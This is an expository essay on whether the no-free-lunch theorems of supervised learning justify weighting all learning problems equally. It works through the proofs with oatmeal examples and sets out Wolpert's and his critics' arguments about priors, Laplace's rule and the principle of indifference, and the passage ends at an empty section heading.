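# Is a uniform average over all learning problems the right baseline for comparing learning algorithms?

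## The no-free-lunch theorem and how it is proved

The no-free-lunch theorems are a family of mathematical results about learning from data. The original ones concern supervised learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program receives examples with the right answers (such as e-mails already sorted into spam and not spam) and then has to supply the answers for new cases. According to the best-known version, if every possible learning problem counts equally, all learning methods, including random guessing, have the same average error on cases they have not seen.

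Opinions differ widely on what this means. Some computer scientists rank the results "among the most important theorems in statistical learning". The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has described them as "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism", after David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that past experience gives no logical guarantee about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, report both views and ask how a theorem on which all learning methods are equal can coexist with learning theory, a branch of mathematics that proves some methods better than others. Much of the answer lies in the words "counts equally". Understanding their role requires going through the proof, which is easier than the theorem's reputation suggests.

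### The terms

A learning problem, or target, is the true rule that assigns labels to inputs, or outcomes to the steps of a sequence. The rule may involve chance. For example, an e-mail with certain words in it might be spam nine times out of ten. A learning algorithm, or learner, is any rule that takes observed data and returns predictions for other cases. This includes a rule that ignores the data and always answers "spam", and one that finds the pattern in the data and then predicts the opposite.

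A learner's off-training-set error is the share of wrong predictions it makes on inputs that do not appear in the observed data, also called the training data. Comparing learners across many learning problems requires a way to average their errors. A prior over problems is a probability distribution that sets how much each problem counts in that average. If every problem has the same weight, the average is uniform.

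Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some predictions over others that fit the data equally well. Someone who has seen 2, 4, 6 and expects 8 has an inductive bias, since a sequence that continues with 10 fits the same three numbers.

### Three breakfasts

In the smallest example in Sterkenburg and Grünwald, a learner predicts on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the results of the earlier days. Three days with two outcomes each make $2^3 = 8$ possible histories, and these are the learning problems. A learner needs one guess for the first morning, one for each of the two possible results of the first day, and one for each of the four possible results of the first two days. That makes seven guesses with two options each, so there are $2^7 = 128$ possible learners.

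Each of the 128 has error 0 in one history, error 1/3 in three, error 2/3 in three and error 1 in one.

We can check this on two learners that should be as different as possible. "Repeat yesterday" predicts that each bowl will be like the last one, and "Opposite of yesterday" predicts that it will be different. There is no previous bowl on the first morning, so both start by predicting T.

| History | Guesses of "repeat yesterday" | Error | Guesses of "opposite of yesterday" | Error |
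|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | TTT | 0 | TNN | 2/3 |
| TTN | TTT | 1/3 | TNN | 1/3 |
| TNT | TTN | 2/3 | TNT | 0 |
| TNN | TTN | 1/3 | TNT | 1/3 |
| NTT | TNT | 2/3 | TTN | 2/3 |
| NTN | TNT | 1 | TTN | 1/3 |
| NNT | TNN | 2/3 | TTT | 2/3 |
| NNN | TNN | 1/3 | TTT | 1 |

"Repeat yesterday" does better in the two steady histories, TTT and NNN. "Opposite of yesterday" does better in the two alternating ones, TNT and NTN, and in the remaining four they tie. Both columns of errors contain one 0, three entries of 1/3, three of 2/3 and one 1. The uniform average is therefore the same for both:

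$$\frac{0 + 3\cdot\frac13 + 3\cdot\frac23 + 1}{8} = \frac{4}{8} = \frac12.$$

The same pattern holds for any learner. Each history produces a scorecard of the days on which the learner was right and wrong, and the scorecard is enough to reconstruct the history. The learner's first guess is fixed, so knowing whether it was right reveals what happened on day one. That outcome determines the second guess, so the scorecard also reveals what happened on day two, and so on. Different histories therefore produce different scorecards. Since there are eight histories and eight possible scorecards, each scorecard occurs exactly once. One scorecard has no mistakes, three have one, three have two and one has three.

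The same argument works for any number of days. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible histories. Every learner makes no mistakes in one of these histories, one mistake in 10 of them, and five mistakes in 252 of them.

Hedging does not help either. Suppose a learner may answer "tasty with probability 0.7", and its error is 0.3 if the bowl is tasty and 0.7 if it is not. Hedging leaves fewer histories with a very low error and fewer with a very high one, but these effects cancel out and the average error stays at 1/2.

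### The theorem for classification

Machine learning more often deals with inputs that have features than with a sequence of days. In the second version of the oatmeal example, one can observe a bowl's temperature, colour and smell before tasting it. Each feature has two possible values, so there are eight kinds of bowl. A target now labels each of the eight kinds as tasty or not, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible targets.

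Suppose the training data cover six of the eight kinds, all labelled N. The other two kinds differ only in smell. Four of the 256 targets fit the training data, and they label the two unseen kinds NN, NT, TN and TT.

The learner must now label the two unseen kinds. Suppose it answers N for the first and T for the second. Its off-training-set error is 0 if the true labels are NT, 1 if they are TN, and 1/2 if they are NN or TT, since it then gets one of the two wrong. The average over the four targets is 1/2. A learner that answers NN, which looks sensible because every bowl so far was bad, also has error 0 once, 1/2 twice and 1 once, but against different targets. All four remaining targets fit the six observations perfectly, so only an inductive bias can make a learner choose between them, and on a uniform average no choice does better than any other.

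Suppose there are a finite number $m$ of possible inputs and two possible labels, and the training data cover $n < m$ of the inputs. Then every learner's off-training-set error, averaged uniformly over all $2^m$ targets, is exactly 1/2. We will call this general result the equal-average theorem.

The proof pairs off targets. For any fixed set of labeled training data, $2^{m-n}$ targets fit the data. Let $x$ be an unseen input. Each of these targets has a partner that has the opposite label at $x$ and agrees with it on every other input. The partner also fits the data, because $x$ does not occur in them. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it makes the same prediction at $x$, which is right for one partner and wrong for the other. The learner is therefore wrong about $x$ for exactly half of the targets that fit the data.

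The same argument applies to every unseen input $x$, so the learner's average error is 1/2 on each one. Its average error over all unseen inputs is therefore also 1/2, even if some are more common than others. The argument also applies to any labels in the training data. Each of the $2^n$ ways to label the $n$ seen inputs leaves the same number of targets and gives an average error of 1/2, so the average over all $2^m$ targets is 1/2. If the training inputs are drawn at random, every possible draw gives 1/2, so the average over draws is 1/2 as well.

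That last step depends on the small assumption that the labels of the unseen inputs have no influence on what goes into the training data. If someone had left out precisely the tasty bowls, a learner could infer something about the missing bowls from their absence. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, states this assumption explicitly for the labels in the training set.

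The theorem also holds for targets that involve chance. Each input then has its own probability of being tasty, from 0 to 1, and "uniform" means that every value in that range is equally likely, separately for each input. A learner that predicts T for an unseen input is wrong with probability 0.2 if the true probability of T is 0.8, and wrong with probability 0.8 if it is 0.2. Values across the whole range cancel in the same way, so the average error is again 1/2. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's exact version, the uniform average covers only how targets label inputs, and the inputs themselves can occur with any frequencies.

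Since the theorem covers every map from data to predictions, it also covers procedures for choosing among learners. The standard procedure, cross-validation, holds back part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and picks the one with the fewest errors on the part held back. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the candidate with the most errors. With a fixed list of candidates, each procedure is a rule from data to predictions, so the pairing argument applies and both average 1/2. Loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation wins on as many targets as it loses on. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concedes that it is difficult to produce a target on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it.

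### What the theorem needs

The proof relies on three conditions of unequal importance: a particular way of counting mistakes, the restriction to unseen inputs, and equal weights for all learning problems.

The count so far used zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. This is the natural choice with two labels. But suppose people grade their oatmeal from 0 to 4, and the loss is the square of the prediction's distance from the true grade (quadratic loss). If all five grades are equally likely, a guess of 2 has an average loss of $(4+1+0+1+4)/5 = 2$, while a guess of 0 has an average loss of $(0+1+4+9+16)/5 = 6$. A learner that always answers 2 therefore beats one that always answers 0, with no assumption about the target beyond equal weights. Under zero-one loss the two would tie, because each would be wrong four times in five.

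So quadratic loss does separate learners, as Wolpert (1995) already pointed out in a working paper for the Santa Fe Institute. The advantage is meagre, though, because the learner that always answers 2 ignores the data, and under equal weights using them would not have improved its score. Wolpert adds that even under such a loss, any learner is equivalent on average to a "randomized" version of itself. The theorem requires what Wolpert calls a homogeneous loss, meaning that the list of losses across all possible true labels is the same whichever label one guesses. Quadratic loss, unlike zero-one loss, does not meet this condition.

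The theorem scores learners only on unseen inputs so that they get no credit for memorising. Most of learning theory instead tests a learner on fresh draws from the same source as the training data, and some of those draws will be inputs it has already seen. Grossman, Knill and Wolpert (1995), in *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers*, object that this rewards memorisation. In the oatmeal example, if all eight kinds of bowl are equally common and a learner reproduces the six labels it saw, its average error over all eight is $\frac68 \cdot 0 + \frac28 \cdot \frac12 = \frac18$. A learner that contradicts everything it saw has an average error of 7/8, and one that always answers T has 1/2. These averages differ only because of the six kinds of bowl whose labels were already known.

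Researchers disagree about whether to leave out the seen inputs when measuring error. In his earlier work, Wolpert argued that off-training-set error is the more natural measure of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded, because when targets involve chance, there is still something to estimate about an input one has seen. For example, a single tasty bowl does not show how often bowls of that kind are tasty. In the 2021 paper, Wolpert describes the measure as neither right nor wrong, but as a tool for telling two abilities apart.

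The dispute matters less for large problems. With 40 yes-or-no features there are about a trillion possible inputs. If these are all equally common and the training data contain fewer than a million examples, a new input is almost never one the learner has seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a lemma by Teemu Roos and colleagues to put the gap between the two measures here at less than about one in a million. The lemma holds for any target, so under equal weights the memorising learner, which did so well on eight bowls, would again score very close to 1/2. Real inputs are seldom equally common, but the two measures are often close even then.

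That leaves the weights. Suppose that, of the four targets that fitted the six bad bowls, NN has a weight of 0.7 and NT, TN and TT have 0.1 each. The learner that answers NN then has an average error of $0.7\cdot 0 + 0.1\cdot\frac12 + 0.1\cdot\frac12 + 0.1\cdot 1 = 0.2$, and the learner that answers TT has 0.8. The counting, the loss and the unseen bowls are the same as before, so this difference comes only from the weights. One could equally well have put the 0.7 on TT, which would have reversed the result.

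### Where the theorem came from

The theorem is chiefly the work of David Wolpert. His *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* (1992) proved an early version, which showed that a priori reasoning alone cannot justify a link between how well a learner reproduces its training data and how well it does elsewhere. Anyone who fits a function to data and trusts it on new cases is therefore assuming something about the physical universe, knowingly or not. Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling", published in 1969, was a precursor in philosophy.

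Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, popularized the result by comparing it to the conservation of energy. In his formulation, good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. For two labels, performance here means a learner's accuracy minus the accuracy of a coin flip, so the total is zero. Wolpert published his full treatment in 1996 as a pair of papers. The first contains the equal-average results and the comparison with anti-cross-validation. The second, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, covers the senses in which learners do differ without any assumption about the target. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

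A year later, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a counterpart for optimisation, the search for an input at which a function takes its best value. It showed that an algorithm's better performance on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on another. Averaged over all functions, a procedure that walks downhill finds low points no faster than one that walks uphill. This paper became better known than the work on learning, with over 10,000 citations by the summer of 2020, and many people who cite "the" no-free-lunch theorem mean this one. The theorem for learning is separate, but the idea is much the same. Both theorems count only points not yet seen and give every possible function equal weight. There is also a weaker result for learning, the existence theorem, which uses no average and shows that every learner fails on some problem that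 another learner solves.

Wolpert was concerned with what one can formally verify about a learner while assuming nothing about the target. He did not think he had shown that the choice of learner doesn't matter. In the introduction to the first 1996 paper, he stressed that he was not calling learners "equivalent in practice, in the real world" (quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald).

But a uniform average still has weights, and the 0.7 in the last oatmeal example shows how much can depend on them. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but replied that adding up performance in this way is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Wolpert has answered that the uniform average is a mathematical tool, and that using it doesn't require believing in such a universe. Both sides accept the proof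 but disagree about whether giving every possible learning problem the same weight is a justified way to compare learners.

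## Arguments for weighting all learning problems equally

The most familiar argument for equal weights relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. Suppose someone has to choose between two learners without knowing anything about the problems the learners will face. By this principle, all possible problems should count the same. The equal-average theorem then applies, and neither learner has an advantage before any evidence comes in.

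Because each step looks harmless, *Determination and the no-free-lunch paradox* (Barnard, 2011) discusses the theorem as a logical paradox, a counterintuitive result correctly proved from assumptions that appear incontestable. Barnard suspects that the uniform prior is at fault, since it has other unpalatable consequences.

### Indifference

The argument combines three claims: that there is no reason to favour any problem, that equal weights are the right way to express this, and that an average with those weights is the right way to compare learners.

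Data do not obviously help to refute the claim that there is no reason to favour any problem. After six bad bowls of oatmeal, four targets still fit the data perfectly. In his 2020 paper, Wolpert makes the same point with the laws of physics as the target. Two scientists build theories from experiments. If one predicts new experiments better in some universes, the other does better in the rest. The experiments done so far may have had the same results in both groups of universes, in which case the scientists cannot use them to tell which group they live in.

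The argument for equal weights concerns what one can say before knowing anything about the problems a learner will face. One could object that nobody chooses a learner in that state. A hospital buying a program to read X-rays knows a good deal about X-rays and about how similar programs have done elsewhere. But the hospital is then not reasoning a priori, and relying on past problems already takes some induction for granted. A more direct objection is that there can be reasons to favour some problems before seeing any data. Some researchers think, for example, that simple rules deserve more weight than complicated ones.

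The claim that equal weights express ignorance is weaker. Someone who has no reason to choose unequal weights may also have no reason to choose equal ones. The learner that answers NN for the two unseen bowls has an average error of 0 if all the weight is on NN and 1 if all the weight is on TT, and other weights can give any value in between. Someone with no view about the weights can therefore say only that the average error lies between 0 and 1. An answer of exactly 1/2 needs as much support as an answer of 0.2 would.

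So ignorance might mean that there is no verdict on which of two learners is better, whereas the principle of indifference implies a tie. This matters in practice because choosing the learner that needs less compute is sensible if the two really tie, but may be a bad mistake if there is no verdict, and nobody can say how likely that is.

Weights that are equal under one way of dividing up the possibilities can be unequal under another. Largely for this reason, few people still defend the idea that a uniform distribution is the objectively correct expression of indifference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write that philosophers and statisticians abandoned this idea long ago.

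Someone who accepts equal weights might still doubt that an average is the right comparison. An average suits a person who expects to meet all problems equally often and cares only about the total number of mistakes. Others may want a guarantee that holds for each problem separately, or to know how much worse one learner can do than another.

Wolpert does not use the indifference argument, and in the paper on meta-induction he denies that the theorems rest on any such "maximal ignorance" reasoning. In 1992 he argued, more cautiously, that one cannot rule out a priori a "maximum-entropy universe", in which all targets are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not dispute this, but note that it is weaker than his later claim. The 1992 claim was only that learners might be equal on average, for all anyone can say a priori, whereas in 1996 he claimed that a priori they are equal.

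### The average over priors

The 1996 paper defends the stronger claim against the objection that real problems do not all have the same weight. Even if they don't, Wolpert answers, changing the weights could just as well help one learner as the other. Loosely speaking, he says, there are "as many" priors under which the first learner has the lower error as priors under which the second does. On this view the uniform prior is, in a phrase that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, "the average case (!)" rather than an unusual one.

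A learner's average error is its error on each target multiplied by that target's weight, summed over all targets. As Wolpert explains, the errors depend only on the learner and the weights depend only on the world. A learner does well if its errors are low on the targets with high weights.

Four targets fit the six bad bowls. Giving one of them a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each produces four possible priors, one for each choice of the heavier target. The learners perform as follows under these priors.

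| Target with weight 0.7 | Error of the learner that answers NN | Error of the learner that answers NT | Error of the learner that answers TT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| NT | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| TN | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| TT | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average over the four priors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of the four priors is uniform, and under each of them some learners beat others, but the averages in the last row are the same. This is because NN has a weight of 0.7 under one prior and 0.1 under the other three, so its average weight is $(0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 1/4$, and the same is true of the other targets. Averaging over the four priors therefore has the same effect as using the uniform prior.

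The general case takes one line. Let there be $N$ targets, let $E_A(f)$ be the off-training-set error of learner $A$ on target $f$, and let $\pi(f)$ be the weight of that target under the prior $\pi$. Let $\mu$ be a rule for how much each prior counts in the average, and suppose it treats all targets alike. Then

$$\int \sum_f \pi(f)\,E_A(f)\,d\mu(\pi) \;=\; \sum_f E_A(f) \int \pi(f)\,d\mu(\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_f E_A(f).$$

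The second step holds because, by symmetry, every target has the same average weight, and the $N$ average weights must add up to 1, so each is $1/N$. The expression on the right is the uniform average, which is 1/2 for every learner if there are two labels. Wolpert derives the result for optimisation in the same way in the appendix to the 2020 paper.

So the average over priors is just the uniform prior over targets again. This is the core of Schurz's (2023) reply in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*. His example is an event with an unknown probability $p$. If all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the expected probability of the event is $\int_0^1 p\,dp = 1/2$. Someone who reasons this way expects the event exactly as much as someone who assumed a probability of 1/2 from the start. In Schurz's terms, Wolpert has replaced a uniform prior with a second-order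 version of it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly object that anyone who doubted that all problems should be weighted equally can also doubt that all priors should be. Wolpert anticipated this objection in a footnote to an earlier paper. He describes a critic who insists that some priors are more likely than others as trying to "jump a level", and replies that the same mathematical result holds at that level too.

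Averaging over priors also gives 1/2, provided one again treats them all alike. One could then average over ways of weighting priors, and over ways of weighting those, and get 1/2 each time. But each level needs its own assumption of symmetry, and a critic who rejected that assumption for targets has no reason to accept it for priors. Going up a level therefore adds no support for equal weights.

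The words "as many" make the assumption easy to miss. The three breakfasts have only eight histories, but there are infinitely many priors, because a weight can take any value from 0 to 1. Two infinite collections can match one to one even if the first is only a part of the second, as the even numbers match the whole numbers. In this sense, there are as many priors that give NN a weight above 0.99 as there are priors altogether, but this doesn't help us compare learners.

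The claim depends on the choice of measure, a rule that gives a size to a collection of priors as length does to a stretch of road. Suppose there is a single unseen bowl, so that a prior consists of one number $p$, the weight of "tasty". If we measure priors by ordinary length, those with $p$ above 1/2 make up half of the total, so a learner that answers "tasty" and one that answers "not tasty" each do better under half of the priors. Now suppose that priors count in proportion to $p$, so that the density at $p$ is $2p$. Every range of priors still counts, but those with $p$ above 1/2 now make up three quarters of the total. The average value of $p$ is $\int_0^1 2p^2\,dp = 2/3$, so the learner that answers "tasty" has an average error of 1/3, against 2/3 for the other learner.

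Wolpert's derivation uses a uniform measure over targets, the analogue of ordinary length. This is well defined when there are finitely many targets, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that in more general spaces a uniform distribution may be ambiguous or may not exist. The uniform measure also seems natural because it treats all targets alike, but whether to treat them alike is the question at issue.

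The phrase "as many" is also imprecise, though less seriously. In the 2020 paper, Wolpert notes that wins and losses balance only when weighted by size. One learner could win on fewer problems than another and still tie with it if its wins were larger.

### The burden of proof

Wolpert also argued in 1996 that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm" to show that the true prior is one under which it beats random guessing. Without that, he argued, the user has no formal justification for the algorithm. He called it "misguided at best" to reply that the real world is not uniform and that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to one's favourite algorithm.

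The last point is sound, as the table of four priors shows. Saying that the weights are unequal does not favour any learner unless one also says how they are unequal. According to Wolpert, people who design algorithms usually do this implicitly, by restricting themselves to a class of problems and arguing informally that their method suits it. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Thousands of person-years of research have presumably produced algorithms that fit the instances researchers care about, even though nobody has written down the distribution of those instances.

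Wolpert also argues that users cannot justify an algorithm by its track record, because doing so assumes that past success is a guide to future success. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each supply an algorithm for any optimisation problem. So far Smith's algorithms have done better on most problems. One rule predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another that Jones will do better from now on. Both rules turn past results into predictions about new cases, which makes them learners, so the theorem applies to them too. There are "as many" universes in which the rule favouring Jones does better as universes in which the rule favouring Smith does, even if Jones always supplies random search.

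Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it curious that Wolpert's critics mostly accepted the burden of justifying unequal weights. Rao, Gordon and Spears argued that the theorem depends on a symmetrical prior. They conjectured that our world has strong regularities, and left it to physics to work out the true prior. In 2005, Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost proposed that the process which presents us with learning problems does not weight them equally, which they called the weak assumption of machine learning. Wolpert agrees, and gives unequal weights as the reason some algorithms tend to do better in practice. But he was asking for a formal justification of some particular set of weights, which his critics did not have.

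Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should have asked Wolpert to justify his own weights. An average needs weights, so anyone who claims that "all learners are equivalent on average" has to defend the weights used. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think Wolpert has done so.

It seems to me<br>

 that both burdens are real, but that they belong to different claims. To say that one learner has a lower expected error than another, one needs weights that favour it. To say that the two have the same expected error, one needs weights under which they tie. Someone who says neither owes no proof. Wolpert's argument turns the user's failure to justify unequal weights into a tie, and for that step he needs the principle of indifference or something like it.

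The user also has to defend less than the particular prior Wolpert asks for. In the oatmeal example, the learner that answers NN beats the one that answers TT whenever NN has more weight than TT, whatever the other weights are, so its user has to defend only that inequality.

### Belief or chance

It is not obvious what "the true prior" in Wolpert's demand could be. A learning problem is a complete rule for labelling inputs, and it is unclear what it would mean for such a rule to have a probability of 0.1.

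The weight on a target rule could be a degree of belief, the confidence a reasonable person has in that rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this reading the easiest to make sense of. But then someone has to explain why a reasonable person would believe in all target rules equally, which leads back to the principle of indifference.

The belief reading also fits badly with Wolpert's own framework, the extended Bayesian formalism. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, a person's beliefs determine the predictions. Someone who gives NN a weight of 0.7 and the other targets 0.1 each will answer NN, and whether this answer suits the prior is not a separate question. Wolpert's formalism has one distribution for the targets and another for the learner's guesses, which lets him ask how well a learner does if the world is not as its designer believes. That question is sensible, but only if the distribution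 of targets is something other than the designer's beliefs.

The alternative is a physical chance, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays within an hour. Wolpert leans this way in a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, where he suggests that someone who knew enough about the laws of physics, the boundary conditions of the universe and human psychology might be able to calculate the distribution of learning problems exactly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that any such distribution governs the universe, let alone a uniform one. Even if one did, the claim that it is uniform would be a factual claim that needs evidence. Wolpert offers none, and he expects the real distribution to be non-uniform.

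Schurz thinks the two readings are confused in much of the machine-learning literature. For a philosopher, a prior is what one may reasonably believe before having any experience. A chance is not a prior in this sense, because it is the same whether or not anyone has had any experience. When machine-learning researchers write of an "objective prior", they mean the true distribution over the possible states of some system.

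Wolpert's case seems to need the prior to be both a chance and a belief. If users must show that the true prior suits their algorithm, a true prior must exist, which sounds like a chance. But the claim that learners are equal a priori is about what one may expect before any evidence, which sounds like a belief. There is no evidence for the uniform distribution as a chance, and adopting it as a belief depends on a principle that Wolpert says he does not use.

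### Equal weights as a tool

In 2020 Wolpert wrote that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving results about non-uniform distributions, and about comparisons that assume no distribution at all. In a 2023 paper on meta-induction, published in a philosophy journal, he went further and called it a "category error" to find epistemic assumptions in the no-free-lunch theorems. He added that their main message is the result about averaging over priors, not the impossibility of inference under a uniform one.

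This defence works for one important result. If two learners have the same total error over all targets but differ on at least one target, each must beat the other somewhere. A prior that puts all its weight on a target where one learner wins favours that learner, so there are priors that favour each. The proof adds up errors with equal weights, but nobody has to believe in those weights to accept the conclusion. This is enough to support Wolpert's point that unequal weights do not by themselves justify any particular learner.

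Learners can tie without exactly equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention that both Wolpert and Rao and colleagues found other priors under which all learners have the same average error. Suppose an even number of the eight kinds of bowl must be tasty, and all targets that meet this condition have the same weight. Half of the 256 targets would then have no weight. After six bad bowls, only NN and TT would remain possible for the last two. The learner that answers NN would have an error of 0 on one and 1 on the other, and the learner that answers NT would have an error of 1/2 on both, so they would still tie. A seventh bowl would break the tie, because its label would determine the label of the eighth. Results of this kind always require some symmetry among the targets, so they do not extend to all priors.

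One part of Wolpert's "main message", that some priors favor one learner and some favor the other, does not require a belief in equal weights. The claim that the two sides balance does, because it relies on a measure that treats all targets alike. The result is mathematically correct once that measure is stated, but as a reason to regard two learners as equally good, it depends on equal weights just as much as the original theorem did. Without equal weights, Wolpert can still establish that anyone who expects one learner to make fewer errors than another is assuming something about which problems are likely. This does not settle whether the assumption is a good one, and it does not support the opposite assumption.

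## Equal weights over which possibilities?

Even if all possibilities should have equal weight when there is no reason to favour any of them, someone still has to decide what the possibilities are. The equal-average theorem gives equal weight to complete learning problems, such as the eight histories of the three breakfasts. One could just as well give equal weight to each possible number of tasty bowls, which can be zero, one, two or three. That would give the eight histories unequal weights, and the learners would no longer all tie.

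### Two uniform priors

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Schurz (2019) distinguishes two uniform priors. A state-uniform prior gives every complete sequence of outcomes the same probability. A frequency-uniform prior gives every frequency of an outcome the same probability and divides that probability equally among the sequences with that frequency. For the three breakfasts, the weights are as follows.

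| Tasty bowls | Histories | State-uniform weight of each history | Frequency-uniform weight of each history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | NNN | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | TNN, NTN, NNT | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | TTN, TNT, NTT | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | TTT | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Both priors treat T and N alike, so both give the first bowl a 1/2 probability of being tasty. Their predictions can differ after some bowls have been tasted. If the first two bowls are tasty, only TTT and TTN remain possible. Under the state-uniform prior these have the same weight, so the third bowl is tasty with probability 1/2. Under the frequency-uniform prior TTT has three times the weight of TTN, so the probability is 3/4.

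The state-uniform answer is 1/2 after any past, because equally many sequences continue with T and with N. Under the frequency-uniform prior, the probability that the first $m$ bowls are all tasty is $1/(m+1)$. The probability that the next one is tasty as well is therefore

$$\frac{1/(m+2)}{1/(m+1)} = \frac{m+1}{m+2},$$

which is 3/4 after two tasty bowls and 11/12 after ten. More generally, after $k$ tasty bowls out of $n$ it is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, a formula known as Laplace's rule. The philosopher Michael Huemer illustrates it with badgers in *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*. After 98 mean badgers in a row, the next one is mean with a probability of 99%. By the same reasoning Pierre-Simon Laplace put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,200 to 1.

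The frequency-uniform prior breaks the tie between "repeat yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday". It ignores the order of the bowls, so any two successive mornings, like the first two, have the same outcome with probability 2/3. After the first morning, "repeat yesterday" is wrong one time in three and "opposite of yesterday" two times in three. Both learners guess T on the first morning and are wrong half the time, so their average errors over the three breakfasts are 7/18 and 11/18 respectively. In the long run, a learner that always predicts the more common outcome so far does better than both, with an average error that approaches 1/4.

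The frequency-uniform prior also follows from a uniform distribution over chances. The theorem for targets that involve chance gives each input its own probability, uniform from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that every morning has the same unknown probability $p$ of a tasty bowl, and that all values of $p$ are equally likely. The probability of $m$ tasty bowls in a row is then $\int_0^1 p^m\,dp = 1/(m+1)$, as before. Both priors can thus start from equal weights over the numbers between 0 and 1, but they differ in whether all mornings share one number or each has its own.

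The result of Wolpert's average over priors also depends on which priors are included. Averaging over all of them leads back to the state-uniform prior. Averaging over only those in which one fixed chance applies every morning leads to the frequency-uniform prior, under which some learners beat others.

### Boole, Carnap and the cube factory

The finding that equal weights can make learning impossible is much older than machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace it to the logician George Boole, who in 1854 considered a bag in which each ball is equally likely to be black or white. Past draws then should not change what one expects from future draws, at least if the bag is so large that drawing the same ball twice is unlikely.

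Rudolf Carnap met the same problem in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) while looking for a function to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. One candidate, c-dagger, is state-uniform because it gives equal weights to all complete descriptions of the world. Carnap objected that using it amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". Another of his functions, c-star, starts with equal weights on the possible frequencies, and for two outcomes it agrees with Laplace's rule.

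Schurz (2023) points out in *In Search for Optimal Methods* that evidence does not correct the state-uniform prior, although people who use priors often reply that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose 90 of the first 100 bowls were tasty. The frequency-uniform prior now gives the next bowl a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89, of being tasty, while the state-uniform prior still gives 1/2. If 50 of the 100 had been tasty, both would give 1/2. So someone who starts with the frequency-uniform prior in a world of fair coin flips will soon predict much as the state-uniform prior recommends, but someone who starts with the state-uniform prior in a world where most bowls are tasty will keep giving 1/2 however many bowls they try.

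This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the frequency-uniform prior neutral. After the eight bowls TNTNTNTN, that prior gives T and N each a probability of 1/2 for the next bowl, because the order of the bowls doesn't affect it. We could instead give equal weights to every possible number of changes from one morning to the next. There have been seven changes in seven steps, so by Laplace's rule another change has a probability of 8/9. On this third uniform prior, "repeat yesterday" and "opposite of yesterday" tie again, but a learner that predicts whichever has been more common so far, change or no change, does better than both.

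Which possibilities count as the finest depends on how we describe the outcomes. This weakens one possible defense of the state-uniform prior, that complete histories are the finest possibilities whereas frequencies lump several histories together. Suppose we describe the same breakfasts but divide tasty bowls into sweet and salty ones. Each morning now has three outcomes, so there are 27 histories, and under equal weights a bowl is tasty with probability 2/3. A learner that always predicts "tasty" is then wrong a third of the time, compared with two thirds for one that always predicts "not tasty".

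The standard philosophical case against the principle of indifference rests on examples of this sort. In a well-known one from Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and we want the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most 1 cm. Equal weights over the possible lengths give 1/2. But the faces have areas of up to 4 cm², and an edge of at most 1 cm means a face area of at most 1 cm², so equal weights over areas give 1/4. Equal weights over volumes give 1/8. The description of the factory gives no reason to choose one of these quantities, so the principle gives three answers to the same question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite van Fraassen's book and a 2016 work by Sandy Zabell for the long decline of objective indifference priors.

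Some philosophers still defend the principle of indifference. In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Novack acknowledges that many think thought experiments have refuted it, but he thinks it survives them. He also discusses Roger White's defence, which holds that those cases don't meet the principle's condition of having no more reason to believe one thing than another. Novack finds that defence unsatisfactory, and Meacham (2013) argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that it fails.

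*Indifference to anti-Humean chances* (Gallow, 2022) attributes a weaker version to John Maynard Keynes and White. It requires equal confidence in propositions for which the evidence is symmetric, but does not assume that a lack of evidence makes all possibilities symmetric. This version may well be right, but to get the uniform average from it, one would first have to show that the evidence for all learning problems is symmetric.

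### Do most possible worlds favour induction?

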